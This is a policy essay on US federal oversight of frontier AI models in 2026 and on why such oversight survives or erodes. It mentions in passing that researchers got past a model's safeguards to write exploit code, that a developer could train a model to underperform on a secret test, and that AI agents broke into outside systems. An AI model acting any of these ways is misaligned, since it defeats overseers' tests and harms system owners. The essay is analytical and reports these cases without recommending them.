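The Federal Register published the order as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.
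2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building would qualify.
3. If it would, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public release may come even later. Each step is voluntary for the developer.

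Unlike the computing threshold in Biden's order, the new benchmark measures the dangerous ability directly, so it could catch a small model that is very good at hacking. But nobody can run the test until the model exists, and a developer that never asks may never learn that its model qualifies.

The order gave Commerce a small part in the scheme and did not name CAISI. The agencies had to consult the commerce secretary, through the director of NIST, when they designed the process, but the NSA director did not have to consult Commerce on a particular model. CAISI, the center with the most experience testing frontier models, therefore had no guaranteed say in which models the scheme would cover.

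The order also came without new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities but had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget. According to the report, gaps in coverage are likely if big developers decline to take part, if the classified criteria are narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

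The administration never closed the testing office. It did end the compulsory reports, and Order 14409 does not bring them back. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, was therefore only half right when he said the administration had discovered the need "to redo something it hastily dismantled".

### The letter to Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, his administration used a much stronger power. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 to the public as a limited version of Mythos 5, its strongest model for cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. According to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane, Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. It could not check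 its users' nationality in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and write code that exploited them. Anthropic's tests showed that less capable models could produce the same results, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave a different reason in his own letter, which was that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models.

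The legal tool was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. It takes effect immediately because Commerce does not have to ask for public comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never one as broad as this.

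Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* raises the strongest doubts about the letter's legality. Commerce cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from a limited set of countries, but applied it to foreigners from every country. It also cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology. Both depend on treating access to a model as an export. Inside the United States, an export requires someone to "release" controlled technology to a foreign person, and a user who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or source code. Commerce had treated cloud computing, which works similarly, as a service outside these rules.

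Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect huge numbers of a model's answers and use them to train a copy, a practice called distillation. But under the same rules, giving a foreigner a finished program does not count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. An analysis in Lawfare was more favorable to the government, saying it had "at least a facially plausible legal framework". A customer sued on 23 June, and Commerce withdrew the letter a week later, which leaves the question largely untested.

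When the Commerce Department wanted to control a model in June 2026, it had to improvise. It might have had a better tool if the administration had not abandoned Biden's AI diffusion rule in May 2025. That rule would have put model weights on the regular list of controlled exports, a step the essay mentions as a possible alternative to the strained theory about releases.

Members of both parties objected to the process. In a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans asked Lutnick on 18 June what criteria he had used and whether other models had the same ability. One of the Republicans was Jay Obernolte, who was sponsoring the bill to put CAISI into law. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the department's own letter and had not needed to. When members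 asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026).

Fortune (2026) reported that on 26 June Commerce allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. Four days later Commerce lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards for future releases. It had also trained a new safeguard that blocked the Amazon researchers' method more than 99% of the time. CAISI tested the safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", though this apparently comes from Anthropic's own account of the settlement. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls.

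CAISI finished that test within 18 days of the suspension. It was narrower than a full evaluation, but a government without a testing office would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account or keep the models suspended longer. This is probably the clearest benefit in 2026 of having kept the office in 2025.

The letter did not breach Order 14409. The order's ban on licensing only prevents its testing scheme from being read as a source of licensing power. The ban does not affect agencies' powers under other laws, which a general clause near the end of the order expressly preserves. Kessler himself linked those powers to the testing scheme when he told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path. Spencer Fane's lawyers conclude that this makes the voluntary scheme coercive in practice. That seems right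 for any company with foreign customers, though the threat depends on a legal theory that a court might reject.

It also makes the scheme easier to abuse. On the day Trump signed the order, Warner and Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that the administration might use testing to punish companies it disliked. The Department of War had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in February, so some observers suspected that the June letter was part of the same dispute. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic is the only company reported to have received such a letter, but the government also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6, which OpenAI first released only to approved customers.

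The episode counts against a simple version of the claim that oversight is faster to dismantle than to rebuild. Commerce imposed a severe control on two models in an afternoon, about as fast as Trump had revoked Biden's order. A government can act that quickly when a letter is enough to impose the control and the company carries it out.

### A framework only the companies could read

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time, but refused to publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with a small group of companies. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework. An official told Axios that the government had no duty to broadcast everything that was unclassified.

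Outsiders therefore know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Officials told companies to hand over models nearly ready for launch, which a group from several agencies would review. During the review, a company would have to keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access to it. If this is accurate, these restrictions go further than anything in Biden's order, which did not limit how a company used its own unreleased models. They would still apply only to companies that had volunteered.

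The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, including the leading Chinese ones, such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for those models. CAISI can still download an open model and test it without anyone's permission, as it did with DeepSeek's in 2025. But the government gets no warning before such a model comes out, and nobody can recall it afterwards.

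There is a good argument for keeping the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the label, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the framework, because the framework apparently covers procedure, confidentiality and the choice of partners. The scheme depends on volunteers, and Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) found that companies outside the briefings might not join because they knew too little about the terms.

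People who usually disagree about AI regulation criticised it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, said the rulebook "doesn't work" if only tech companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who favours light regulation, called it a "de facto licensing regime" and thought it might be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach. Lori Trahan, the Democratic co-author of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a civilian agency in charge.

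The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected more specifically that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch an error. The federation proposed that research centres already under contract to the Defense Department check the tests, and that NIST publish the criteria for trusted partners. Neither change would require a law or reveal the benchmark to the public.

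### The testing center in 2026

While the security agencies were writing the new scheme, CAISI kept losing its leaders. The administration hired a director in April and fired him within days, according to the Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) cites an official as saying that everyone had understood Fall's appointment to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In early November there was still no permanent director, and the director of NIST was doing both jobs. The search had by then lasted longer than the 98 days the AISI took to get its first director in 2023 and 2024.

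The center's budget stayed at $10 million, a small fraction of what Britain gives its institute. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the center more money and support. The center stopped publishing its evaluations. Members of Congress began asking why in August, but the administration has given no public explanation.

In September Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Commerce Department adopted the term. By 30 September, NIST's general web page on AI was titled *Super intelligence* (2017). The testing center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), with no reported change in its duties.

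On 12 October CNA, citing The Information, reported a plan to transfer three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the center. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes AI decisions. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

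Even before the reported transfer, the center had little formal independence. It has always belonged to a department whose secretary the president can dismiss at will, no statute protects it, and Lutnick had already rewritten its mission once. Critics fear that it will now lose its independence, because testers who answer to the president's advisers may find it hard to report that a favoured company's model is dangerous, or may soften their findings. The center had stopped publishing before anyone reported the transfer, so the transfer cannot be the original cause of the silence. The earlier arrangement with Kratsios and Cairncross could be the cause, since it began in the spring, but the timing alone does not prove it.

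On a more hopeful reading, the center will gain influence and perhaps money. Test results are only useful if someone with power acts on them, and Order 14409 had given the center only a marginal role in the process. The NSA director must consult both Kratsios and Cairncross, among other officials, before labelling a model, so working for them would give the center's staff a way to influence that decision. Britain's institute also moved closer to its prime minister in 2026, and received more money a few months later.

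However, the British institute moved as a whole, with its directors and testers, while the American plan takes three senior people out of a small office. If the center is still roughly the size it was in January 2025, they are about a tenth of its staff. They may have more influence in the White House while the office they left runs fewer tests. A larger budget for the center or a return to publishing would support the hopeful reading, but neither had happened by early November.

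### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised to prevent their AI from hacking or entering systems "in unintended ways", after a summer in which AI agents from several companies had broken into outside systems. The companies also promised to let "independent auditors" assess whether their systems worked as intended, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Trump called this "self-policing", and his administration has not said how it will check that the companies keep their promises.

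The accord may improve safety inside the companies, but it doesn't increase the government's capacity to test models. A company that hires an auditor can limit what the auditor sees or end the contract. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, asked what role remains for government testing if companies are also arranging their own evaluations. The government could check the auditors, but the center has few staff with the skills to do so, since checking an audit takes the same skills as doing one.

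Five days after the accord, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group that reports to him and his chief of staff. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. Its job is to coordinate the government's work on AI and the government's dealings with companies, consumers and other groups, to keep the United States ahead. Its named leaders include no one from Commerce, and neither Kratsios nor Cairncross, who were supposed to take charge of the center's officials.

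As of October, the NSA decided which models the government should test, and a mixed group of officials reviewed them. Commerce housed the main civilian testers and could block exports, while the Super Intelligence Force coordinated everyone. This may work well enough while they all want the same thing, but it would be harder to say who was responsible if a dangerous model went through 30 days of review and nobody objected.

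### The codification bill and the election

H.R. 9363, Obernolte's bill to put the center into law, passed the House science committee on 25 June. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend the money, so the center would still depend on a yearly budget. Obernolte proposed amendments to raise the amount to $100 million and remove a limit on how many technical experts the center could hire. He withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and the chairman promised to settle the funding later.

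The bill would also rename the office the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore its old initials. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, it will lapse, as Obernolte's similar bill did two years earlier.

The year-end defence bill was one last chance to put the testing center into law, but none of the AI provisions that Lau and colleagues list for the bill would do so. In mid-November the House and Senate had still not agreed on a final text, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Defense Daily's *Kaine* quoted a senior senator who expected the text to be settled together with defence spending. Leaders of both parties in the House wanted to add limits on chip exports to China.

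By then Democrats had won both chambers of Congress in the 3 November election. On 1 December Lau and colleagues put the Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This is limited evidence of support for model testing, because the question also covered data centres, which many communities oppose for reasons such as electricity prices.

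The new majority can investigate without Trump's agreement. From January, its committees can subpoena the unpublished framework, ask for the center's missing evaluations, and question officials about the letter to Anthropic. Democrats have promised many such investigations, although some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee that would take over part of their work. A new House caucus on AI safety has members from both parties. Trahan's rewrite of the FRONTIER Act would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors with little human involvement.

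Passing laws will be much harder. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House if every member votes, and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Funding is more promising, because Trump also needs annual spending bills. Congress could include $100 million for the center in one of them, and he would be unlikely to veto a whole department's budget over a sum that small. His officials could still be slow to use the money to hire staff.

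### January 2025 and late 2026 compared

| Item | When Trump took office | Late 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports on training and safety tests | Compulsory | No general federal duty | Lost |
| Access to models before release | Agreements with two companies | Agreements with at least five, plus the framework | Wider |
| Criteria for covered models | Public computing threshold | Classified benchmark, unpublished framework | More direct, but secret |
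| Risks the presidential scheme covers | Cyber, biological, nuclear and others | Cyber | Narrower |
| Published evaluations | Two in the previous three months | None since the summer | Worse |
| Leadership of the testing office | A director in post for almost a year | Part-time acting director | Worse |
| Budget of the testing office | $10 million a year | $10 million a year | Same |
| Statute for the testing office | None; two bills had just lapsed | None; one bill through committee | Same |
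| Power to block a model | Never used | Used once, for 18 days | Stronger, but legally doubtful |

The administration quickly rebuilt the parts of AI oversight that it could create by signature or by agreement with companies. The framework was finished about four months after Mythos Preview was announced. The AISI had taken 302 days to sign its first two testing agreements, whereas CAISI had added three more companies before Trump signed his order. CAISI could move that fast because it already had testers, methods and two working relationships to copy.

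The parts of federal model testing that depend on money, staff and a willingness to publish stayed flat or got worse. A flat budget was in effect a cut, because the center had more than twice as many companies to work with and much more capable models to test. The administration also chose to ask for volunteers rather than bring back compulsory reports, which it could have required from developers under the Defense Production Act, as the Biden administration had.

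The government is arguably better placed to see dangerous models before release in late 2026 than it was in January 2025, but the public is told less about what it finds. The loss of published evaluations should be the easiest to reverse, because if the center has kept testing, it needs only permission to release what it has already written.

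## Who defends oversight once it exists

On 26 June 2026 Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House to let CAISI keep publishing. He had seen reports that the center had been ordered to stop. He wrote to Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the White House officials whom Lutnick had invited to help manage it. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), he said that published results help outside researchers, and that the center's tests of DeepSeek's models had warned American businesses about security flaws. The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the halt in publishing to August, at least a month after Budd's letter. The center was still not publishing in November.

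Budd was opposing a White House of his own party to defend an office that a Democratic administration had founded less than three years earlier. Political scientists' theory of policy feedback, the effect of an adopted policy on later politics, predicts this kind of defense. If the theory holds for AI oversight, a body should get harder to remove with each year it exists, and later policy swings should do less damage than earlier ones.

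### From benefits to defenders

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) distinguishes two kinds of policy feedback. Resource effects come from the money, authority and incentives a policy provides. Interpretive effects come from what people learn from the policy, such as which problems government can solve and which politicians to thank or blame.

Resource effects begin when a policy gives a group benefits to organise around. After Congress made pensions for Civil War veterans more generous, the veterans organised to demand still better ones. Sometimes the policy also helps build the organisation. Swedish unions grew partly because the state let them run unemployment funds, which gave workers a practical reason to join.

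Once a policy exists, people make commitments based on it that they cannot easily reverse. They buy a house near a new motorway, train for a job the policy created, or plan their retirement around a pension. Repeal would then take away the original benefit and also waste what they put into those commitments. A politician who proposes repeal therefore faces an organised group whose members know what they would lose.

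Public pensions show how hard it can be to reverse an established policy. US Social Security pays today's pensioners out of today's workers' contributions. Moving to private savings would make one generation pay twice, for its parents' retirement and for its own, and Pierson thinks this put major privatisation out of Reagan's reach. In Britain, Thatcher could shift much of the provision to the private sector because Labour and Conservative governments had alternated so often in the 1960s and 1970s that no earnings-related state pension had matured. Frequent policy changes can thus prevent policy feedback from starting, which is a danger for a body as young as the AISI was in January 2025.

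Interpretive effects matter most for voters. Pierson borrows two conditions from the political scientist Douglas Arnold. Voters must notice an outcome, and they must be able to trace it to a government decision and to the people who made it. A cut in a monthly pension meets both conditions, but a slightly higher price caused by a tariff usually fails the second.

Pierson admitted that researchers had many persuasive examples but little idea how common the effects were. Eric Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) gave a partial answer by following US reforms for years after Congress passed them. "The passage of a reform law is only the beginning of a political struggle", he wrote (quoted in SoRelle's 2025 review of his later book, *Countermobilization*). Reforms lasted when they broke up the arrangements opponents could have used to reverse them, and when businesses invested on the assumption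 that the change was permanent. Airline deregulation did both. Congress freed fares and routes in 1978 and closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had controlled them, at the end of 1984. By then airlines had rebuilt their networks around hub airports, and bringing back the old controls would have wrecked those networks.

### The tax reform that eroded

The Tax Reform Act of 1986 had far more support in Congress than most laws. According to Bishop-Henchman's *Back to the Future?*, it passed the House by 292 to 136 and the Senate by 74 to 23. The act cut the top personal income tax rate from 50% to 28% and the top corporate rate from 46% to 34%, and paid for the cuts by abolishing tax breaks.

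Congress soon began to undo the Tax Reform Act of 1986. It raised the top personal rate to 31% in 1990 and to 39.6% in 1993. The Cato Institute notes that less than ten years after the Act, the tax code was again full of deductions and credits. Graetz (2007), in *Tax Reform Unraveling*, judged the changes "neither revolutionary nor stable".

The theory explains this fairly well. The benefit of a simpler code was spread thinly over everyone, while each lost tax break had hurt a particular industry that wanted it back. The congressional committees that granted tax breaks still existed and could grant new ones every year. Hardly anyone had invested money in simplicity itself. Tax Notes says more bluntly that the Act did nothing to change tax politics, whereas Reagan's 1981 tax cuts transformed them. Those cuts included indexing tax brackets to inflation, so Congress no longer got a tax rise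 each year without voting for one.

The low corporate tax rate lasted, at 34% and then 35%, until Congress cut it to 21% in 2017, and the companies that paid it had good reason to defend it.

### The Affordable Care Act in 2017

Obama's health law had almost none of that early consensus. No Republican in either chamber voted for the final bill in 2010, and the party campaigned on repeal for the next seven years. In January 2017 Republicans held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

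By then about 20 million people had gained health insurance under the Act, and 31 states had accepted federal money to expand Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. Hospitals were treating fewer patients who could not pay. The House passed a repeal bill by 217 to 213 on 4 May, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would leave 23 million more people uninsured by 2026. The main associations of hospitals and doctors opposed the bill, as did several Republican governors whose states had expanded Medicaid. On 28 July the Senate rejected a much narrower repeal by 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting against.

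One more Republican vote would have produced a tie, which the vice president could have broken. John McCain, who cast the best-known of the three votes, also objected to the rushed procedure, so policy feedback was not the whole reason repeal failed. But it made repeal difficult enough that a party with full control of government narrowly failed to pass it. In December Congress removed the penalty for going without insurance, a part of the law that imposed a visible cost and had few supporters. In 2025 it also made heavy cuts to Medicaid.

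The two cases give little reason to expect a bipartisan vote to protect AI oversight. The 1986 tax law eroded even though both parties had supported it, while the health law survived its worst year despite passing with support from only one. Agreement between parties seems to have kept the British and South Korean AI institutes going through a change of government. But each has faced only one such change, and the tax law also looked safe two years after it passed.

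### When feedback fails or turns hostile

*The Democrats' Misplaced Faith in Policy Feedback* (Galvin and Thurston, 2017) argues that politicians rely far too much on the theory that policies create their own defenders. Many policies never gain defenders because people do not notice them. A year after Congress passed Obama's $787 billion economic stimulus, almost two-thirds of respondents to a Pew survey did not believe it had created jobs, and only 51% of Democrats thought it had. Much of the money had gone into things like preventing cuts to state services, and people find it hard to feel grateful for avoided cuts.

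Even grateful voters may not reward the party responsible. Republicans who got insurance through the Affordable Care Act became more likely to support the law, but not necessarily the Democrats. Galvin and Thurston, writing before the Senate vote on repeal, thought the law was vulnerable. It survived, and the finding about Republicans helps explain why, since repeal would have hurt the party's own supporters. Galvin and Thurston also identify a trade-off. The policies with the broadest support tend to belong to neither party, and a policy becomes more exposed to a change of power the more closely voters link it to one party.

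Renaming the AISI in June 2025 turned a Biden project into one that Republicans could claim as their own, even though dropping the word "safety" looked like a defeat for the institute's founders. Budd might have written the same letter about a body still called the AI Safety Institute, but it would have been harder for him.

Policies can also mobilise their opponents. Patashnik (2022), in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State*, coded 1,932 *New York Times* articles from 1960 to 2019 that used the word "backlash" about domestic policy. The counts were highest in 1964 and 1966, when the articles were mostly about civil rights. The next highest were in 2017, 2016 and 2019, by which time the subjects had spread to health, trade and immigration. The vast majority of backlashes with a clear direction were conservative. A word count in one newspaper is a crude measure, since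 journalists may just have started using the word more, but it is harder to explain the spread to new subjects that way.

In *Countermobilization* (2023), Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses or overreach. According to SoRelle, opponents also need the means to organise and an opening in the political system. One of Patashnik's examples is a 1970s federal rule that required new cars to have a device that stopped them from starting until people buckled their seat belts. Drivers hated the device, which annoyed millions of them every day, and nobody could identify an injury it had spared them. In 1974 Congress banned regulators from requiring it.

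A law that covers many industries can be harder to defend because it makes opponents in all of them. Pierson cites David Vogel's finding that the safety and environmental laws of the early 1970s applied to many industries at once, which gave executives a common cause and helped create or revive business lobbies such as the Business Roundtable. This may be part of the reason Colorado's AI law, which covered hiring, lending and housing, fared worse than California's law on frontier models. A frontier law makes opponents of only a handful of companies, though they are very rich.

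SoRelle objects that Patashnik's definition includes ordinary lobbying over costs, and would reserve the term for people who feel they are losing status. The distinction is useful for AI because a company that fears a delayed product launch will often settle for a shorter delay, while someone who thinks testing is a plot by "doomers" probably won't.

### Who gains from AI oversight

| Group | What it can gain | How visible the gain is | Why it might hold back |
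|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | One federal testing partner, with access to classified expertise | High, because their staff work with the testers | Tests can delay a release or embarrass the company |
| Auditors | Work that the law obliges someone to buy, as under Illinois's SB 315 | High once the duty begins | Few firms depend on this income yet |
| Security agencies | Early warning of models that are good at hacking | High inside government, hidden outside it | They may prefer to run the tests themselves |
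| Insurers | Evidence for pricing the risk of accidents | Moderate, and only if someone publishes results | They can exclude AI risks from their policies |
| The public | Fewer attacks and accidents | Very low | Most people have never heard of the center |

The public has the most to gain from oversight but is the least likely to notice its benefits. When a test leads a company to fix a dangerous model before release, the public sees nothing happen, so Arnold's first condition is not met. Accidents are easier to see, but they tend to create demand for new oversight rather than support for the existing office.

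Secrecy further reduces the number of people who will defend oversight. When CAISI stopped publishing, it cut off those who had used its work outside government and outside the leading companies, such as researchers, insurers and businesses choosing a model. Order 14409's classified benchmark has the same weakness, whatever its security benefits, because outsiders can't see its value and so won't defend it.

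Nor has anyone invested much in federal testing so far. A developer with a testing agreement has signed a non-binding document and assigned some staff. If the center closed, the developer would lose a useful partner and perhaps some prestige, a much smaller loss than an airline losing its hub. Mandatory audits could change this, because auditors hired and trained to meet a legal requirement would lose their business if it were repealed, so they would lobby to keep it.

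### What the defenders have won

Before Trump took office, companies and other groups asked Congress to make the testing office permanent. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, welcomed its renaming in 2025, according to CIO Dive. MacKenzie quotes Brad Carson attributing the office's survival to support from legislators, industry and the public, though his organisation offered no polling on public opinion. By August 2026, OpenAI, which had joined the earlier appeal to Congress, was also asking for more money for the office, according to ABC News.

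All this may have helped keep the center open. Lutnick could have closed it without asking anyone, but doing so would have upset companies the administration wanted on its side. Still, its defenders have not won it a larger budget or a statute, and Budd's letter did not get its reports published. Supporting the center costs a company little, since taxpayers provide the money and nobody is penalized for failing to secure it.

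Opponents of the first draft of the June 2026 order did much better than the center's defenders. After they lobbied, the White House cut the government's maximum time with a new model by two-thirds. CyberScoop also reports that the final text gave companies significant influence over which models the scheme would cover. The opponents had a deadline and had to persuade only one decision-maker to change a specific number, whereas the center's defenders needed many separate decisions in Congress.

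These two campaigns are compatible. A company can want a skilled government tester and also want that tester to have little time and no veto. Pierson describes how an interest group gains influence over a policy that works only with information or skilled people the group controls. CAISI needs the developers to hand over their models, so its most important defenders can also set the terms it works under, and policy feedback then preserves the office and keeps it weak.

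### Building a body that a successor can't easily remove

Terry Moe argued in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that people who create an agency know their opponents will one day run it, and design it accordingly. De Figueiredo (2001), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation*, lists the methods Moe described. The founders can write detailed instructions into law, staff the agency with professionals who will protect their own independence, limit political supervision, place it in a friendly part of government and give the courts a larger role. In the United States, a statute locks in these arrangements because a minority can often block its repeal. A statute offers much less protection in a parliamentary system, where a new majority can change the law. This is one reason a British statute might protect the AI Security Institute less than its supporters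 hope.

Founders who protect an agency from their successors also limit their own control over it. An agency that ignores a hostile president's instructions will also be slow to follow a friendly one's, and Moe thought that fear of successors produced agencies that no sensible person would design if the goal were effectiveness.

Statutes are hard to update, which is an especially serious drawback for AI. Congress may take years to amend a law whose computing threshold has gone out of date, and Obernolte could not settle even CAISI's budget and staffing limit when his bill reached committee. A statute can leave such details to the agency, but a hostile administration can then set them. A sensible compromise would write the agency's existence and its duties to test and publish into law, and leave the thresholds and methods to its staff.

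Even a statute and a separate organisation may not be enough to protect oversight. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961 so that arms control would have its own advocate in government. *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (2019) records that the State Department absorbed the agency's functions in 1999.

Multi-year funding would help an oversight body hire specialists, because they could expect their jobs to outlast the next budget. But it would also take away some of Congress's ability to punish a body that did poor work or favoured one company. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, founded in 2010, went further and drew its money from the Federal Reserve, so it did not depend on an annual vote in Congress. Its own leadership and Congress could still reduce its funding. In February 2025 its acting director, whom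 Trump had chosen, declined to request the next quarter's money, and that July Congress cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

Charging AI companies fees would give them a reason to defend oversight. Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992, and the money lets the agency employ more reviewers and decide faster. The companies have become some of the strongest defenders of its budget. They also negotiate its performance targets every five years, when Congress has to renew the fees. Splitting CAISI's $10 million budget among the five developers with testing agreements would cost each of them $2 million, a trivial sum for any of them. But the center could hardly afford to lose one of its five customers, and if testing stayed voluntary, a company that disliked a result could stop paying. A compulsory fee, which the government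 would collect whatever the tests found, would avoid much of that problem.

Founders can also spread the work over several agencies, so that a successor has to dismantle it in each one. If Commerce closed CAISI now, the National Security Agency would still have its cyber tests, but the government would lose much of its civilian testing of other risks. Spreading the work also makes it less clear who is responsible, and it divides a small number of specialists among offices that may each have too few.

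### When both sides leave each other's work alone

In Moe's account, the founders of agencies insulate them because they are uncertain about the next election. De Figueiredo is less gloomy in the published version of his paper (2002), where he concludes that two parties that expect to keep alternating in power may tacitly agree to leave each other's programmes alone.

Suppose each party has one programme, which is worth 2 to its founder in every term and costs the other party 1. If both programmes survive, each party gets 2 − 1 = 1 per term. If each party scraps the other's programme whenever it wins and revives its own, the party in power gets 2 and the party out of power gets −1. A party that wins with probability *p* can then expect

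2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1

per term. That is worse than 1 as long as *p* is below two-thirds. Both parties therefore do better under a truce when elections are close, provided they care enough about future terms to give up the immediate gain from scrapping. If one party wins 90% of the time, it expects 1.7 from fighting and has no reason to stop. The weaker party expects −0.7, so on one of its rare turns in power it will accept a clumsy, heavily insulated agency to protect what it can.

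De Figueiredo concludes that where opponents can block a law at many points, only electorally weak groups will insulate their policies. Such groups rarely have the votes to do it, so he doubts that electoral competition is a main cause of inefficient agencies. Democrats were in a similar position in December 2024, when they had good reason to put the AISI into law but lacked the votes.

The truce also requires each side to have something to lose. In January 2025 Trump had no AI testing scheme that Democrats could threaten, so he would have gained nothing by sparing Biden's order. He has one now. If Republicans come to value the classified tests, and Democrats want civilian testing and published results, each party will have a programme that the other could cancel after the 2028 election. Such a truce avoids the question of whether a party should try to bind its successors, because either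 side can end it the day it takes office.

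## When unequal speeds become a one-way ratchet

If either party breaks the truce between them, each new government removes what the last one built. Supporters of the ratchet claim expect this to leave less AI oversight after every round. Whether they are right depends on how each dismantling affects the next rebuilding, as simple arithmetic shows.

### Two governments taking turns

The following model is only an illustration, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An oversight body's capacity runs from 0 (none) to 1 (full). A friendly government builds it up for four years, a hostile one dismantles it for the next four, and the two keep alternating. Capacity changes at a steady pace until it reaches 0 or 1.

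Suppose building capacity from 0 to 1 takes three years and dismantling it also takes three. Capacity then spends as long near 1 as near 0. Its average over the eight-year round is 0.50, and it is below 0.50 half the time.

Now suppose that dismantling takes only half a year. The friendly government's term is unchanged, with an average of 0.5 for three years and a full year at 1. The hostile government's term has an average of 0.5 for half a year and then nothing. The average over the round is

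(3 × 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 8 ≈ 0.34,

and capacity is below one half for 66% of the time. The country has lost almost a third of its average oversight, but full capacity still returns in every round. Unequal speed alone therefore gives no ratchet.

Slow building doesn't create a one-way ratchet either, even if it takes longer than a government lasts. If full capacity takes five years to build, a friendly government with a four-year term reaches 80% of it before leaving office, and the next friendly government reaches the same level.

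For the peaks to keep falling, each dismantling must also make the next rebuilding harder. Suppose rebuilding takes 50% longer each time, so that three years become 4.5, then 6.75, then about ten. Friendly governments still have only four years, so each gets less done than the last.

The peaks can also rise. Suppose building always takes six years, but hostile governments leave more oversight in place each time, first 0.1, then 0.2, then 0.3. Each friendly government then starts from a higher level than the last and reaches a higher one.

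| Time to build | Time to dismantle | What changes from round to round | First four peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 3 years | Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 years | Half a year | Nothing | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 5 years | Half a year | Nothing | 0.80, 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 |
| 3 years at first | Half a year | Each building takes 50% longer than the last | 1, 0.89, 0.59, 0.40 |
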